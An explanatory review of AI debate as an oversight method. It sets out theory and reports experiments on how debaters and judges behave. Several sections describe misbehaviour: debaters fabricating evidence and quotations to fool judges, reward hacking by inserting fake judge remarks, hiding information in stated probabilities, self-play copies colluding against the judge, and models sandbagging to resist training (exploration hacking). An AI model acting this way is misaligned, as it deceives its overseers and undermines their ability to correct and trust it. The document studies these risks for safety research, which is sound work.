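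The cheap-talk model doesn't predict such poor results for competitive debate, because a Bayesian judge can ignore babbling and should be no worse off for hearing it. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute the drop to real judges' susceptibility to fabricated evidence and overconfident claims, both of which they found in the transcripts. The choice of judge also matters. The first two rows of the table involve the same two models with the same incentives, but the competitive scores differ by nine points.

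The published scores also suggest that competition made the judge too willing to accept a response. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on math problems, we can calculate precision and recall from *F*₂ and *F*₁, which weights them equally. In competitive debate, the judge flagged only 34 per cent of the mistaken responses, though 88 per cent of its flags were right. In collaborative debate, it flagged 97 per cent of them, and 72 per cent of its flags were right.

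*F*₂ penalises missed mistakes much more heavily than false alarms. If 60 per cent of responses contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every response would score 88. Some of collaborative debate's advantage may therefore come from making the judge more suspicious rather than better informed.

Competitive debate also did badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With two small models, its accuracy fell from 88 per cent with four model calls per problem to 47 per cent with eight. Collaborative debate stayed at about 90 per cent, roughly what the better model achieved alone.

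These results are good evidence that current models told to win by any means can mislead a model acting as judge. They are weak evidence about equilibria, because nobody trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. A model that makes up evidence because it was prompted to win might stop if its opponent learned to expose the fabrications.

### Winning honestly with another aim

Even a perfect verdict rule leaves the debaters some freedom, because many arguments may win. Suppose the judge asks only whether the ledger contains any irregular payments, and it contains 256. Alice can prove that it does by showing any one of them. If she always shows one that a particular manager approved, she wins honestly and also casts suspicion on the manager. Choosing one payment out of 256 can convey up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information that the judge didn't ask for.

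*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* therefore treats a debate protocol as both a check and a communication channel. A debater's total utility is

$$U = \Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

where Φ measures success at the task, such as winning, Ψ measures some other effect of the debate, and λ is how much the debater cares about that effect. The concern is a debater that keeps Φ acceptably high and uses its remaining freedom to increase Ψ. For example, a debater might correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame.

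The paper works this out for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each of *T* steps. Alice also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is "yes" and lowers every one by Δ if it is "no". Honest debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. If Δ is small enough, Bob has no grounds for a challenge, and Alice wins about as often as she would without the shift.

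The record of random outcomes that the judge sees still contains evidence of the shift. Detecting a bias of size Δ in a coin takes about 1/Δ² tosses. By the same reasoning, the record's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until little remains to learn.

In the published protocol, the safe range for Δ is below 1/2,400 even in the most favourable case, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about six million steps. This method matters for very long computations but not for debates with a few dozen arguments. In short debates, the greater danger is probably choosing among true arguments, as in the bridge example. The theorems don't measure that danger.

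As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but a constant shift does not, so Bob can detect shifts about √*W* times smaller, but the judge has to examine more steps. Alice could try to avoid this check by raising the odd-numbered probabilities and lowering the even-numbered ones for "yes", and doing the reverse for "no", so that her average error stays close to zero. The paper claims only to limit the strategy it analyses, not to keep the transcript free of hidden information.

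In these theorems, Ψ measures how much the judge's view of the debate reveals. Revealing more is not harmful in itself, because a Bayesian judge who understands Alice's strategy makes decisions that are at least as good on average with more information. Harm would arise if the judge ignored how Alice selected her evidence, or perhaps if another AI system that knew the code read the transcript.

### Does training find an equilibrium?

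An equilibrium is only useful if training reaches it. Developers usually train models by *gradient methods*, which repeatedly make small changes that improve the reward. In a zero-sum game, such changes can lead away from the equilibrium. For example, suppose Alice chooses a number *x*, Bob chooses a number *y*, Alice receives *xy* and Bob receives −*xy*. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. If both players adjust at the same time with step size η, their new numbers are

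$$x' = x + \eta y \qquad y' = y - \eta x$$

and therefore

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step takes them further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps as when they started. Debate training might cycle in a similar way: Alice perfects a misleading trick, Bob learns to answer it, Alice switches to another trick, and she returns to the first once Bob has forgotten the answer.

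Other learning methods avoid this problem on average. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by using the single best strategy from the start. If both players' regret per game approaches zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium of the zero-sum game. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether this is feasible when a move can be any passage of text. There are *N* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 bits.

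They assume that a player can find its best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Surprisingly, earlier work showed that this is not enough. In the worst case, an efficient method still has regret of order √*N*, which is hopeless here. But if the player adds random noise to the payoffs before looking for the best reply, its regret after *T* debates is only of order

$$\sqrt{T \ln N}$$

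Ignoring constant factors, regret per debate falls below 0.1 after about 70,000 debates. The noise helps because it keeps the player from overreacting to the opponent's latest move.

This result assumes that a debater can find the best reply, which is the hardest part of debate training because it may require finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The guarantee also applies to average play over the whole of training, while developers normally deploy the final model.

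Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge, on 100 reading questions where only the debaters saw the text. Adding noise to the judge's feedback and randomness to the debaters' wording made the judge correct more often than in ordinary debate. The improvement was only just significant (*p* = 0.045 in a one-sided test), and nobody trained the debaters, so the result is weak evidence that noise helps training reach an equilibrium.

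### Debaters who do not know the judge

Regret also matters when debaters have to discover what convinces the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which a debater learns only from verdicts and never sees the right answers.

One example has a single yes-or-no question. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments, without knowing which argument is sound. If she uses the sound one, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the unsound one, the judge gives whichever answer Bob names. Alice keeps using any combination of answer and argument that wins. A quarter of the time, she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, and Bob could defeat her by naming the right answer.

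But suppose Bob only wants to limit his losses in the worst case, where Alice has the right answer and the sound argument. He then loses every debate whatever he says, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including agreeing with Alice. If he agrees, she may keep giving the wrong answer forever. Lechner and colleagues instead count only the losses that Bob could have avoided. He then always objects, and Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before she finds the right combination.

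Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards average success, so if Bob tried objecting, he would learn that it increases his reward. The example is therefore most relevant when Bob never tries it.

In another of their examples, even debaters who minimise worst-case regret may get half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to investigate cooperative training, as Chen, Niu and colleagues do. Both examples are artificial, and neither shows how often opposition would slow learning in practice.

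Each wrong verdict by the judge can also cause many wrong answers. For any number *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* × *d*. With *d* = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause on the order of a thousand wrong answers. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the right answer in all but *k* rounds, the number of mistakes is only slightly more than *k* in the long run.

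### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, UK AISI sets out what a developer would have to show about training:

1. Some pair of debaters with realistic computing power plays an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Training has settled at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater.
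3. This local equilibrium is also approximately a global one, so that no very different strategy would do much better.

A proof could establish the first claim, and developers could support the second by showing that further training brings diminishing returns. The third is much harder to support. UK AISI notes that algorithms can efficiently solve Stackelberg games that are small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledges that debate isn't such a game. It also has no good evidence that training would avoid settling into a poor local equilibrium.

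The sketch treats *exploration hacking* as the main danger, though UK AISI calls this judgement "mostly a hunch". Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, so a model could protect its present behaviour by never trying certain high-reward strategies. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. The debaters would then appear to have reached an equilibrium, even though a better strategy was available.

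UK AISI therefore asks for *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. Developers could train another model to predict what further exploration would earn, or take many samples from a model they trust and see how much better the best one does. They could also keep training Bob while holding Alice fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that training had not missed an important strategy. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

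The last test would also help with a 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that developers use Alice's average reward to judge whether prover-estimator training has worked. If Bob replies as well as possible, Alice can earn a high reward only by answering most questions correctly. But her reward will also be high if Bob is badly trained, so developers would have to rule that out first.

Even with exploration guarantees, the sketch covers only settings where a few mistakes do little damage. It also requires training to continue during deployment, because a model that behaved well in training might otherwise change its behaviour afterwards.

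### When training changes what a debater wants

The prosecutor's goal stays the same throughout the trial, but training can change an AI debater's goals. UK AISI points out that a debater aware of this may care about how a debate will change it, as well as about who wins.

Self-play makes this especially important, because both debaters are copies of one model and every debate changes the same weights. Suppose both copies would prefer training to leave some feature of the model alone. Let Ψ measure how well the debate protects that feature, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Their utilities then add up to

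$$U_A + U_B = 1 + 2\lambda\Psi$$

The sum of the debaters' payoffs depends on what they say, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The argument that all equilibria have the same value no longer applies, and the debaters may have a reason to cooperate against the judge.

For example, suppose Bob knows an objection that would raise his chance of winning from 1/2 to 1, but using it would lower Ψ by 1. He would gain 1/2 and lose λ, so he stays silent if λ is greater than 1/2. Alice would make the same choice in his position. If λ is close to zero, winning matters more than Ψ, and the original analysis is still approximately correct. The reward that developers write down does not determine λ, so its size is an empirical question.

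*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models can resist training in this way. The researchers fine-tuned language models to underperform strategically on certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring out the hidden abilities. The models successfully resisted in tests involving biosecurity and AI research, while still performing well on related tasks. Since the researchers had taught them to do this, the result doesn't show that debate training would produce such behaviour. However, current frontier models without this fine-tuning sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training.

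## What debaters have done in experiments

Experimenters can vary what the judge sees, how long the debate lasts and how capable the debaters are. The two formalisms imply different answers to most of the questions these experiments can settle.

| Question | Interactive proof | Persuasion models |
|---|---|---|
| Does debate help a judge who already has all the facts? | Yes, if the judge lacks the computing power to work out the answer | No, because an ideal Bayesian has already worked it out |
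| Do extra rounds help if they bring out no new facts? | Yes, if the first objection leaves a dispute that the judge can't settle | No |
| Does the gain vanish if nobody can verify quotations from a hidden text? | Yes, unless the judge can settle the last step in another way | Yes, because disclosure turns into cheap talk |
| Does a sceptical judge do as well with one consultant? | No, if a lone debater can't prove its claim efficiently | Yes, if the judge knows what evidence the consultant has |
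| Do stronger debaters make verdicts more accurate? | Yes, if both improve and can still find each other's mistakes | Yes, but only until they find the best evidence |

The two columns are consistent on quotations, but both could be wrong. True accounts may be more coherent than false ones even when the judge can't check anything.

In most experiments, researchers prompted a trained language model to argue and did not change its weights. These experiments show how judges respond to the arguments that models already produce. To find out what happens when debaters learn what a particular judge will believe, researchers have to train the debaters on that judge's verdicts, and few have done so.

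### Facts that only the debaters can see

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018 with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, and the debaters chose which pixels of each digit it saw. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

A debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't change its colour, so this was a disclosure game. The large gain fits Milgrom and Roberts's result that opposed parties can inform a naive judge.

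Later experiments used a story instead of the digit. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual design. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge answers a question about it without reading it. Each debater defends one of two answers and can show the judge certified quotations. In the consultancy condition, there is only one debater, who has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. A judge who guesses is right half the time in both conditions.

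The first debates about such stories lasted only one or two turns, with people as debaters and judges. They did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Michael and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) got positive results with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges in this kind of experiment did even better when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

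Experiments that hide pixels or a story from the judge are disclosure games by construction. When the story is hidden, the debaters' advantage is that they have read it, and the judge could remove that advantage by reading for half an hour. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from checking reasoning. Success in these experiments therefore supports the disclosure model much more than it supports the theorems about PSPACE.

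The design also makes the comparison with consultancy depend heavily on how credulous the judge is. Suppose that a debater with the right answer can find an impressive quotation 80 per cent of the time, and a debater with the wrong answer can do so 20 per cent of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time. A sceptical judge, who believes the consultant only after seeing an impressive quotation, is right 80 per cent of the time. Now let two debaters argue before a judge who sides with whoever has such a quotation, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. This judge is right with probability

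$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.8$$

In this example, debate helps a credulous judge exactly as much as scepticism would have helped that judge with a single consultant. When debate scores 30 points higher than consultancy in an experiment, the only reason may be that the judges believed the consultant too readily.

### Strategies evolved to persuade

If the arguments that win debates were not the ones that inform the judge, selecting debaters for their win rate would make verdicts worse. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* by evolving the debaters' prompts. The language model's weights never changed, so its debaters count as prompted rather than trained, but the prompts improved under competition.

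The experiment began with 35 instructions for how to argue, five in each of seven families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Debaters using these instructions competed in tournaments of debates about hidden stories. After each tournament, the weaker half of each family was removed, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. This process ran for 20 generations.

Reedi and colleagues ranked the strategies by Elo rating, a system from chess. The ratings are numbers fitted to past results so that strategy *i*, with rating *R*ᵢ, beats strategy *j* with probability

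$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of the time. In a second version of the experiment, two strategies worked as a team, and their joint rating depended on how often the judge reached the right answer. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the goal.

Reedi and colleagues found that strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions. With a model of 7 billion parameters and ten questions, the correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.892. They measured accuracy by having each strategy argue against a copy of itself, so the result shows that judges do better when both sides argue well. It doesn't show how judges do when a skilled debater defends the wrong answer against a weaker opponent who defends the right one.

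The correlation may also be due in large part to incompetent debaters. One of the seven families consisted of deliberately inept strategies, which the researchers kept bad by eliminating the best of them. In a run with 100 questions, their average rating stayed below 300, while the rationality family rose above 750. A judge naturally learns less from two inept debaters. It is harder to tell whether the very best persuaders inform the judge better than merely good ones do. In the last two generations of that run, the family of deceptive strategies overtook the rational ones, which is worrying.

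Debaters evolved for persuasion did at least as well on new questions as those evolved for truth, and the gap between their accuracy on training questions and on new ones was up to 13.94 per cent smaller. Reedi and colleagues suggest that a team rewarded for the right answer has little reason to explain itself, whereas a debater rewarded for persuasion has to anticipate objections. The training sets contained only 3 to 100 questions, so overfitting was easy. Still, the result counts against the cooperative debate that Chen, Niu and colleagues favour, because the cooperating debaters were trained with known answers and did no better on new questions.

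### Judges who can see everything

The two formalisms differ most clearly when the judge can see the whole problem, because it then needs no disclosure. Early results were mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a study led by Kenton, covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that study found that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

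*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* may explain why. The experiments used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debates, a second copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. Consultancy had no critic. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and all the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right.

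No debater or consultant had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so consultancy is a stronger alternative to debate here than in the experiments with hidden stories, where half of the consultants have to lie.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two *F*₁ scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The researchers also read transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked something out for itself instead of summarising what the debaters had said.

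| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

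Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing was 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairings, some other difference between the models could also be responsible.

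Much like the judge in an interactive proof, the successful judges couldn't reliably find a mistake but could confirm one that somebody pointed out. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, yet it could check whether a proposed rule fitted a particular grid. Debate mainly helped these judges reject wrong solutions, which they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The ideal Bayesian of the persuasion models would have learned nothing from either the solution or the objection.

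More advocacy didn't provide the benefit of an opponent. When the researchers added a second consultant to the programming tasks, scores didn't improve significantly in the first pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the last.

Further rounds rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. One objection may be all that these tasks require, so the result may not count against the theory that each round lets the judge settle harder questions. A single input on which a program fails proves that the program is wrong, and the judge can check the failure by following the code. Longer debates should matter only when the judge can't tell whether the first objection is sound.

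The two failures don't fit the disclosure model well. Milgrom and Roberts's result suggests that the least sophisticated judges should gain most, but in these two cases they gained nothing. The model assumes that even a naive judge recognises evidence when a debater shows it, which a judge that treats every objection as mere testimony cannot do.

Debate may also become less reliable as the debaters become more capable relative to the judge. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in Elo rating, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Reedi and colleagues found the opposite trend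 because they improved both debaters equally and measured how well the judge chose between them.

### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

Real judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. Rahman and colleagues (2025) sorted human and model judges into groups with mainstream and sceptical beliefs to see how those beliefs affected debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses a similar design with 507 human participants, each of whom took part in only one session, so that one debate couldn't influence the next.

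The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in turns of at most 100 words. The judges answered before and after reading the debate. Judges in the consultancy condition instead talked to a single copy, which defended either the true or the false statement.

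| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). It is a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. Random guessing would produce 46 correct answers on average, and 53 could easily be luck. The debate made people more accurate, but this group alone doesn't show that it made them more accurate than guessing. Better evidence comes from another condition, in which 127 people judged a debate before discussing it with one another. They were right 63 per cent of the time after reading it, which is hard to explain by luck.

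The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the two headline results suggest. The final accuracies differ by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct.

These debates come close to cheap talk because the judges had no source text and the debaters had no verified quotations to show them. Since both debaters were copies of a capable model that could probably answer the question correctly, the cheap-talk model predicts verdicts unrelated to the truth. The 63 per cent result is modest evidence against that prediction. A likely reason is that judges could compare the arguments with what they already knew about the world, and false arguments are harder to reconcile with that knowledge.

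Judges were also right more often when they were more confident. Among people who judged debates alone or before a discussion, 61.3 per cent of answers were right. Of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right, but only about a quarter of answers were that confident. A developer could use only confident verdicts as rewards, but training would then reward debaters for making judges confident.

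Language models, which had no belief planted in them beforehand, did worse as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that change could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A Bayesian judge would have ignored such a debate, but Gemma apparently let it reduce its accuracy to about the level of a coin toss.

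The researchers also told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief about each subject. Debate pushed the model further towards that belief, raising its accuracy from 91 to 93 per cent when the belief was true and lowering it from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent with a true belief and raising it from 11 to 21 per cent with a false one. We would see those figures if the judge adopted the consultant's answer, right or wrong, 40 per cent of the time with a true belief and 26 per cent of the time with a false one. This judge deferred too readily to a single advocate, but kept its prejudice when it heard two opposing ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, as debate raised its accuracy with a false belief from 4 to 20 per cent.

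Discussion among judges is another reason to be cautious about the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 26 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 19 and 26 per cent respectively. This probably reflects conformity more than skill at lying, since judges in the minority were far more likely to change their minds than judges in the majority.

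### Debaters trained on the verdict

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the first attempt to train debaters, which was based on Irving and colleagues' proposal. That attempt did not significantly increase judges' accuracy, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which reports the first success. In the 2024 experiment, debaters learned by playing against themselves, arguing about stories hidden from the judge. Each debater had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training made a model answer honestly.

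In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained models to debate without hidden facts. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition mathematics problems. Bob, the same model in a different role, wrote a critique. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was *r*, the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. Training updated the debaters' shared weights after each batch but never changed the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

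For comparison, one model was trained to write solutions for the same judge without an opponent, and another was trained with rewards for matching the known answers.

| Reward from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 per cent, of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important difference came later in training. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

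Accuracy fell because of *reward hacking*, in which the model learned to exploit mistakes in how the judge awarded the reward. Alice began to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such remarks. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Plain accuracy would have hidden the problem, because a judge who accepts everything is right 75 per cent of the time if 75 per cent of solutions are right. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

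Training also overrode the debaters' instructions, both good and bad. The standard prompt told Bob to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he got no reward for it. In another experiment, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but later ignored the instruction and reached about her usual accuracy. Overriding a prompt is a mild test, however, compared with overriding a dishonest aim that a model has acquired in training.

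Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycling that can occur when two players learn against each other. They played each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players seemed to improve during the first quarter of training, and neither clearly improved after about 40 per cent. The researchers saw no clear cycles. These results are consistent with an approximate local equilibrium, although very different strategies might still have done better.

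All of this required restrictions on Bob. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They mention another team's experiment on easier problems, in which Alice's accuracy also rose while Bob learned to win with spurious objections. Such a debate lacks completeness, because a correct solution can lose.

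Extra rounds help a weak judge more than a strong one in interactive proofs, and Kenton and colleagues found the same in their experiment. They weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him, although it could have checked the solution. Letting Alice reply made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable and almost restored the accuracy that training achieved with the normal judge, but a reply made no difference with the normal judge. The extra round revealed no new facts, so a Bayesian judge would not have needed it.

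The same experiments suggest a less favorable interpretation of Reedi and colleagues' result. Training for a judge's approval kept rewards on old and new problems closer together than training on known answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge on one problem fools it on most others, while each mathematical skill helps with fewer problems. A small gap between training and test rewards can therefore come from either good reasoning or a widely effective trick. However, Reedi and colleagues' strategies also kept their accuracy on new questions, so tricks can't fully explain their result.

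Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he learned slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. For this pair of models, proving the answer to the judge was much harder than knowing it, although the theorems assume that an honest debater who knows the answer can also prove it.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, a protocol supported by a theorem, on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They call this the first complete test of the protocol. They took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but in their subtitle they still describe the outcome as "incentive misalignment".

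Li and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who used a debate-like method to train models for mathematical reasoning at a large scale. One model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. The second critic adds a step to the exchange between Alice and Bob and addresses Bob's worst problem, spurious objections. The work suggests that a second layer of criticism is useful in practice, but it doesn't by itself test whether a weak judge can supervise a strong debater.

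### How the predictions fared

| Question | Prompted debaters | Trained debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Does debate help a judge who has all the facts? | Interactive proof supported and persuasion models contradicted, if the judge checks objections | Interactive proof supported, persuasion models contradicted |
| Do extra rounds help without new facts? | Persuasion models supported; interactive proof untested, since one objection may have been enough | Interactive proof supported and persuasion models contradicted, for a weakened judge |
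| Does the gain vanish without verified quotations? | Untested | Untested |
| Does a sceptical judge do as well with one consultant? | Untested | Untested |
| Do stronger debaters make verdicts more accurate? | Supported for both models when both debaters improve and the text is hidden | Supported for both models when the text is hidden; untested otherwise |

The experimental results in the first two rows are weaker evidence against the persuasion models than they seem. They contradict the assumption that the judge has already thought everything through, which nobody believes about a real judge. A Bayesian judge who is still ruling out logical possibilities, as in Hacking and Pettigrew's account, could also learn from an objection.

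The experiments didn't test the fourth row because their judges lacked the scepticism that unravelling requires. The model judges tended to believe a lone advocate too readily, and Kenton and colleagues froze their judge's weights, so it couldn't learn from experience. A judge that retrained alongside Alice might have learned to distrust any solution containing praise from the judge. No one has compared debate with consultancy before such a judge, so part of debate's measured advantage may come from the judge's credulity.

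The third row needs a simpler experiment. Researchers could run the same debates about hidden stories with the quotation-checking software on and off, and tell the judge whether it was on. If accuracy without the software fell to 50 per cent, cheap talk would be the right model of unverified argument. If accuracy stayed well above that, as it might given the human judges' 63 per cent, judges would be getting information from the arguments themselves that neither formalism accounts for.

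## Language models in persuasion and disclosure games

The debate experiments did not settle whether a sceptical judge could learn as much from one advocate as from two. Games with one sender and one receiver are easier to analyse, and economists have worked out what an ideal sender would say and an ideal receiver would believe in many of them. Researchers can therefore measure how far language models depart from that ideal.

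### Cheap talk that reveals too much

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, without any training, in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. Each model was given a number ω between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to estimate it. The prompt explained the payoffs, which were highest for the model when the estimate was ω + *b*, where *b* is the model's bias. In equilibrium, the model should reveal only which of several intervals contains ω.

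The models revealed far more. The information scores below run from 0, when messages give no information about ω, to 1, when they identify which twentieth of its range ω falls in. The scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which failed too often to follow the required format.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models gave |
|---|---|---|---|
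| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models added their bias to the true number ω rather than giving vague answers. With a bias of 0.12 and ω = 0.40, a model would typically output 0.52. A receiver who knows this pattern can subtract 0.12 and recover ω. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest.

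If the receiver always subtracted 0.12, a strategic sender would say 0.64 instead. But the receiver in this experiment was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to the models' messages afterwards, so it would have subtracted any larger exaggeration too. Against such a receiver, the sender loses 0.12² ≈ 0.014 on average by revealing everything and about 0.050 by playing the two-interval equilibrium. The fitting in effect adjusts the program to the sender's rule, so the game resembles Bayesian persuasion, where the receiver knows that rule. With these payoffs, a sender that commits to a rule does best by revealing everything. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would be vague when vagueness would benefit them, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge.

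Some models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. When the researchers instead gave a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a correct interval in 9 to 35 per cent of messages, but GPT-5.5's rate fell from at least 65 per cent to at most 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been following the hint rather than solving the game.

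Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite Cai and Wang's (2006) laboratory test of the same game, in which people also revealed more than the equilibrium predicts but, like the models, revealed less as the conflict of interest grew.

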